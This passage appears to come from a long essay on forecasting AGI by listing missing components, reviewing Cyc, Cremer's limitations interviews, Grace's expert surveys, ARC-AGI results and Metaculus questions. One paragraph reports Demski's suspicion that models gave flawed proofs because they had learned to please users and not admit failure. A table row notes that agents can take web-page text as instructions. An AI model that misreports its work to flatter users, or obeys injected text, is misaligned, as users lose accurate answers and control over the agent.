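Suppose AGI needs 30 more components. Ten of them cause failures that anyone can see in today's models, and the other twenty don't. The first forecaster has a 90% chance of listing each of the ten and the second has a 70% chance, but both have only a 5% chance of listing each of the other twenty. On average, their lists contain ten and eight components, with 6.35 in common. The formula gives a total of 12.6, so the forecasters would again conclude that they had missed about one component, when they had missed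 about eighteen.

Ecologists have the same trouble with fish that hide at the bottom of the lake, so they fish in more than one way. A forecaster could similarly compare lists from people who rely on different evidence, such as a psychologist who studies how children learn and a manager who has tried to replace an employee with an AI agent. The lists by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues are a poor pair for this purpose because both start from research on human abilities. Even with better lists, the result is best read as a minimum, because neither the psychologist nor the manager could have seen an obstacle that appears only in systems more capable than today's.

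### Components that nobody needs to build

Lists can also be too long. A forecaster may include an ability that AGI doesn't need, or one that needs no separate work because it comes with another advance. Several of the abilities that Zhou and colleagues measured came with training in step-by-step reasoning.

Demski describes how changes in training can remove a limit that looked fundamental. We can't expect a model that only imitates human text to do much better than the people who wrote it. From late 2022, OpenAI also trained its chat models on human ratings, so the limit became how well people can recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one. From 2024, developers trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and for those problems human ability was no longer the limit. A list of missing components made in 2021 could reasonably have included "writes better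 than its training data", but that ability didn't need its own research project.

Benson-Tilsen and Demski agree that language models need far more data than people do. Demski used to think this was a deep limitation, but the BabyLM Challenge changed his mind. Its entrants train models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and more passes over the same data, their models have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. This suggests that developers haven't tried very hard to use data efficiently while they had plenty of it. It isn't evidence that a model could match modern ones after training on so little data, because GPT-2 is weak by current standards.

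Another shortcoming on Demski's own list was soon fixed. When he asked models to prove something new, they produced plausible proofs that contained a basic logical error, and in newer versions the errors were only harder to spot. He suspected that the models could recognise a valid step but had learned to please the user instead of admitting that they had failed. Whatever the cause, AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

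Benson-Tilsen draws a different lesson from abilities that arrive unexpectedly. When a model does something that people thought would require general intelligence, they should conclude partly that the model is more intelligent than they expected and partly that the task needed less intelligence than they expected. The second conclusion shortens the list for anyone whose target is a set of useful tasks, because fewer components are needed. But Benson-Tilsen's target is a system that keeps working out new things as humanity does, and for that target the second conclusion means only that the task was a poor test and the component is still missing.

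Forecasters can allow for both kinds of error by giving every row a probability of being needed. If the invented forecast keeps its even chance of a fourth component but adds a one-in-four chance that continual learning proves unnecessary or arrives as a by-product, the median moves earlier, from mid-2035 to the second half of 2034. Raising that one-in-four chance to slightly more than one in three would cancel the delay from the fourth component.

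## How have earlier lists of missing components fared?

A forecaster can estimate how often these lists go wrong by looking at old ones. Researchers were naming what AI lacked long before language models existed, and some of their lists are now old enough to check. For each list, a forecaster can ask whether anybody built the missing components, whether they arrived when expected, and whether general AI followed.

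### Cyc and the price of common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down one fact at a time. Typical entries were that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat thought AI programs broke down in unfamiliar situations because they lacked this kind of knowledge. He also thought they couldn't learn without it, since a learner understands new things by relating them to old ones. So people would have to enter the first large stock of facts by hand. Cyc would then learn by reading, and when it had read everything it would run experiments.

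In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) estimated the labor needed for one part of the project, entering a one-volume desk encyclopedia. It had about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They assumed one person could enter a paragraph a day, which comes to about 150 person-years, or seven and a half years for a team of twenty. They gave themselves roughly a decade. They also stated what would count as failure, which few forecasters do. For example, they would rethink the entire project if they couldn't represent one article of each of about 400 kinds within a few years.

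Encoding what the encyclopedia said was easier than encoding what its writers expected readers to know already. Lenat and colleagues give the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To understand this, a program must know that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To explain why he heard it, they had to add that people pass on news about the famous, and then why people do so, which led them to draw up a tree of human motives. In autumn 1985, the average article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that after the first few thousand, they would need only one new entry for every ten articles.

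Lenat's estimates of the whole job grew as the work went on.

| Estimate made | Amount needed | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, probably twice that | None given | About 2,000 person-years spent by 2017 |
| 1991 | 10 million facts, after which Cyc would learn more easily by reading | 1994 or 1995 | About 1 million by 1995 |
| 2001 | 100 million facts, as many as a typical person knows | 2007 | About 24 million by 2017 |

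The three thresholds aren't quite the same, so the growth from 250,000 to 100 million exaggerates how far Lenat changed his mind. But his estimate of the effort was accurate. He predicted 1,000 person-years, or probably double that, and his team spent about 2,000. By then the team had entered roughly a hundred times as many rules as his first estimate called for, and Cyc still couldn't teach itself by reading.

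In a second article called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the team had spent a person-century and entered about a million facts by hand. He had "very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* announced that Cyc was ready for use. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

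Lenat's team built what was on its list, with roughly the resources he had estimated, but the system didn't gain the expected ability. Armstrong and Sotala found the same gap in many forecasts, which gave no reason to think that the planned work would be enough. A forecaster who had tracked Cyc by counting entries would have reported steady progress for thirty years.

Language models later acquired much of common sense by a method that Lenat had ruled out. In a 1995 article, he compared the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence using "advocated" instead of "feared". "They" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. Language models, which learn from that kind of evidence on a huge scale, now routinely resolve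 them.

Not everyone agrees that the problem is solved. In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus argues that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", though not necessarily in Lenat's way. In 1995, Lenat had asked whether users could get far with something simpler than Cyc, and said that experience would decide. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, written thirty years later, treats the question as still open. But for most of the uses Lenat listed, such as correcting "sock" to "dock" in a sentence about a wooden dock, the question seems settled.

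### Forty limitations of deep learning

Carla Zoe Cremer asked experts what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, still couldn't do. *Deep limitations* (Cremer, 2021) reports 25 interviews from 2019 and early 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. The target was a system, or several working together, that performs like an average adult on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant work.

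The experts named 40 limitations. Cremer didn't merge the ones that overlapped, and warned that the true number could be larger or much smaller. She chose not to ask the experts for dates, so readers can use the study to check whether the limitations have been overcome, but not whether that happened when the experts expected.

Optimists and pessimists often pointed to the same gaps but disagreed about what would close them. The optimists thought more computing power and steady improvement might be enough, and some suspected that researchers had already made all the basic discoveries. The pessimists expected that closing the gaps would require new ideas, and one of them said, "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere."

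Cremer traced most of the disagreement to five questions about abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, planning and intervention. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) still used them to describe the dispute three years later. The table lists those five questions and four limitations raised in the study or in later discussion of it.

| Limitation | Late 2026 | Evidence |
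|---|---|---|
| Building and analysing sentences by the rules of grammar | Gone | GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing in 2025 |
| Forming abstract concepts | Largely gone | Near-perfect scores on abstract puzzles |
| Generalising to unfamiliar situations | Smaller | Models work out most new game-like environments without instructions |
| Modelling causes and explanations | Smaller | Same evidence, but models were poor at judging physical events on video in 2025 |
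| Planning | Smaller | Software tasks of up to 27 hours, at 50% success |
| Learning by acting in a real environment | Holds in part | Models learn by trial and error in training but keep little of what they learn on the job |
| Needing far more data than people do | Holds | Benson-Tilsen and Demski agree on this, though they disagree about dates |
| Being fooled by inputs designed to fool them | Holds | Agents can mistake text on a web page for an instruction |
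| Conscious perception | Unknown | No agreed test |

Only one of the nine items clearly no longer holds, and three still hold at least in part. That suggests less progress than one reader saw in 2023, when he or she looked through all forty and thought AI had already overcome most of them. But the nine aren't a representative sample. Five were included because experts disagreed about them, which probably makes them harder than average, while the same reader picked out the grammar item because it already looked out of date.

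In another online discussion, a commenter said that deep learning by itself would "never" produce causal models or long-term planning. The claim about planning now looks wrong, unless reinforcement learning counts as something more than deep learning. The experts who named the need for data as a limitation were right, but it didn't stop the progress shown in the rest of the table, because developers found more data.

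A plain list of forty limitations also doesn't show which ones cause others. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) later had groups of experts draw diagrams of how milestones depend on one another, then look for early ones that would warn of the rest. If the experts in 2019 had drawn such a diagram, they might have noticed that grammar and abstraction could both improve with the same models.

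### Milestones with dates attached

Surveys of AI researchers do include dates. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new, larger group the same questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared both sets of answers with what had happened by 2023. The second and third columns below show the year by which the experts thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

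| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers where no answer is definitely right | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
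| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The first survey impressed Alexander. He counts six milestones that came earlier than expected, six that came later, and only one, Angry Birds, that fell outside the experts' 90% range. By the dates in his table, seven or eight came late, depending on whether a half-year delay counts. Either way, the errors were small and went in both directions.

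The second survey did much worse. Nine milestones had happened by 2023, all before the experts' dates, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Three of the nine had already happened when the experts answered. For instance, AI reached the poker milestone in 2019, but in 2022 the experts estimated it was five years away. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, although the experts had estimated these would take four to ten years.

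The score of nine to nothing is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks. Almost every date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so almost any milestone reached by 2023 had to count as early. The 10% figure doesn't have this problem. If the experts had judged their uncertainty well, about three of the 32 milestones should eventually have arrived that early, but eight had done so within a year.

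Alexander suspects the later survey was worse, despite six more years of evidence, because people asked about a hard problem choose a time span that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, and give about the same span whenever they are asked. The median shift in the experts' dates between the surveys was three years, halfway between the six years expected if they had repeated the same time spans and the zero expected if they had kept their earlier dates. In 2016 this habit did not hurt accuracy because five or six years happened to be about right.

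Alexander found almost no relation between the order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. The experts expected AI to master Angry Birds first. This less famous result matters more to a forecaster who counts components, because when every component is necessary, the forecast depends mostly on which one comes last, and these experts could barely predict the order. Three months to a year is a short time to judge an ordering, so the correlation may have risen since.

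In 2026, AI proved theorems of the required standard, forty years before the first survey's date and eleven years before the second's. That error is far larger than any Alexander could count. Robots, however, are at least five years later in folding laundry than the first survey predicted. In November 2026, Erdil was still predicting that they would do it at about human speed within the next year.

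It is too early to check the surveys' dates for general AI, but the dates have changed. The 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wiki describes the first change as a fall of about eight years, but it is measuring the time remaining, which fell from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier. The other 12 years of the 14-year revision came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

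### A gap that opened three times

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. AI had nearly solved them by early 2025. Chollet said that about half the tasks had turned out to be solvable by brute force, with a program searching through possible rules until one fitted. In March 2025 ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which AI systems again did poorly.

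A sceptic writing online the next month used the new puzzles to argue that AI had made little progress towards general intelligence. The sceptic wrote that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 "would mostly just be a flat line", with zero for every model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 and under 5% for the newest reasoning models. Commenters disputed some of the zeros, because the leaderboard by then gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.8% and didn't list several of the older models. One predicted that within a generation or two the models might suddenly learn to solve the puzzles and reach very high scores.

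That is roughly what happened. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

The flat line was accurate when the sceptic drew it, but it could not support a forecast. ARC Prize had designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for the AI of the day, so low scores at the start were guaranteed. A model also scores zero on a puzzle whether it is far from solving it or almost there. The sceptic had said in advance that a high score would mean some progress towards AGI, but not AGI itself, and that years of low scores would mean slow progress. By that standard, the result counts against the post's claim of slow progress. The post's main prediction, that there will be no AGI at the start of 2030, is still undecided.

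In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version of its benchmark and the third to open a gap between people and AI models. People could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

| Model | When | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
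| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | |

Whether this gap has closed depends on the set-up. It closed in about six months in the adapted set-up, but in the standard one, which allows a fair comparison between companies, the best of these models still misses a fifth of the points, and Anthropic's Fable is ahead of OpenAI's Astra. A forecaster predicting what a product can do would accept the adapted set-up, since a company can sell the model with whatever software it needs, but someone asking what the model can do by itself would not.

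Each gap closed faster than the one before. The first took more than five years, the second at most twenty months, and the third half a year with the adapter. A forecaster in early 2025 who allowed another five years for on-the-spot reasoning, because the puzzles were getting harder, would have set the date much too late. But crossing it off the list when models beat the first version would have been premature, since the models of early 2025 could solve almost none of the second set, let alone the third. The trend rests on only three intervals, and developers now target these benchmarks in a way that nobody did in 2019.

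General AI didn't follow from any of the three. ARC Prize never said it would, and expects to keep finding tasks that people do easily and AI can't. If it could no longer find any, that would be better evidence of general intelligence than a perfect score on a particular set of tasks.

### Several tests for one system

The forecasting website Metaculus has two popular questions about when general AI will arrive, which Alexander calls "Easy" and "Hard". Both work like a short list of components, with the extra condition that a single system must pass every item.

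| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Pass the SAT, the American college admission test | Answer expert-level questions on any subject |
| Other mental skill | Interpret ambiguous sentences | Pass programming interviews |
| Action | Play video games | Assemble a Lego set |
| Both questions | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person; explain all its choices to the judges | Same |

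Both were open when Alexander described them in 2023. Most of the separate abilities in the table no longer look difficult. Language models handle ambiguous sentences and programming problems well, and they get close to full marks for knowledge in the AGI score. The Lego set is the exception. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected a robot to assemble any such set by 2026, and respondents to the 2022 survey expected it by 2027. Robots are only now approaching human speed at laundry, so they may well miss both dates.

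The rules also make the date depend on things other than ability. Somebody has to assemble the system and hold a Turing test with competent judges. If no company sees a reason to do either, the question can stay open for years after AI could have met its criteria. The Easy question has the opposite weakness, because a system could pass it without being able to do most jobs. Alexander notes that both questions require less than the survey's question about every human task.

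The site's users forecast better than chance. An analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, compared their forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Alexander calls the AI margin about half the overall one, though it is closer to 70%. AI may be harder to predict than elections, or the site's AI questions may just be harder.

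### Which mistakes people remember

The oldest forecasts were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985, and the mathematician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Lenat's forecasts for Cyc and the promises about driverless cars were also too early. So was the AI 2027 team's forecast for RE-Bench scores in 2025, though by months rather than decades. The experts of 2022 and the sceptic with the flat line underestimated progress.

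AI forecasts have been too optimistic about some tasks and too pessimistic about others, so a forecaster can't correct them by always adjusting in one direction. In the same survey, the same researchers expected laundry too early and mathematics too late. The direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of task. Since about 2020, abilities that a model can learn from text, or practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, have mostly come sooner than people expected. Abilities that need a body, or that must handle rare situations on real roads, have mostly come later. Angry Birds fits neither group, and the most likely explanation is that few people were working on it.

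Even this pattern rests on cases that weren't chosen at random. Cyc is famous because it was so large and failed so visibly. Speech transcription was also on the 2016 list, and Alexander's first table gives 2022 as the year AI matched people at it, four years earlier than the experts forecast. But people rarely write about a component once it works. Designers replace a benchmark once AI solves it, so the benchmark people are discussing is nearly always one that AI fails.

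The record is also skewed because milestones that arrive earlier than forecast are counted first. Among the milestones that people dated in 2022, the early ones are already in the tables, but the late ones won't all be there until the 2030s. Grading those forecasts today therefore makes the experts look more pessimistic than they eventually will.
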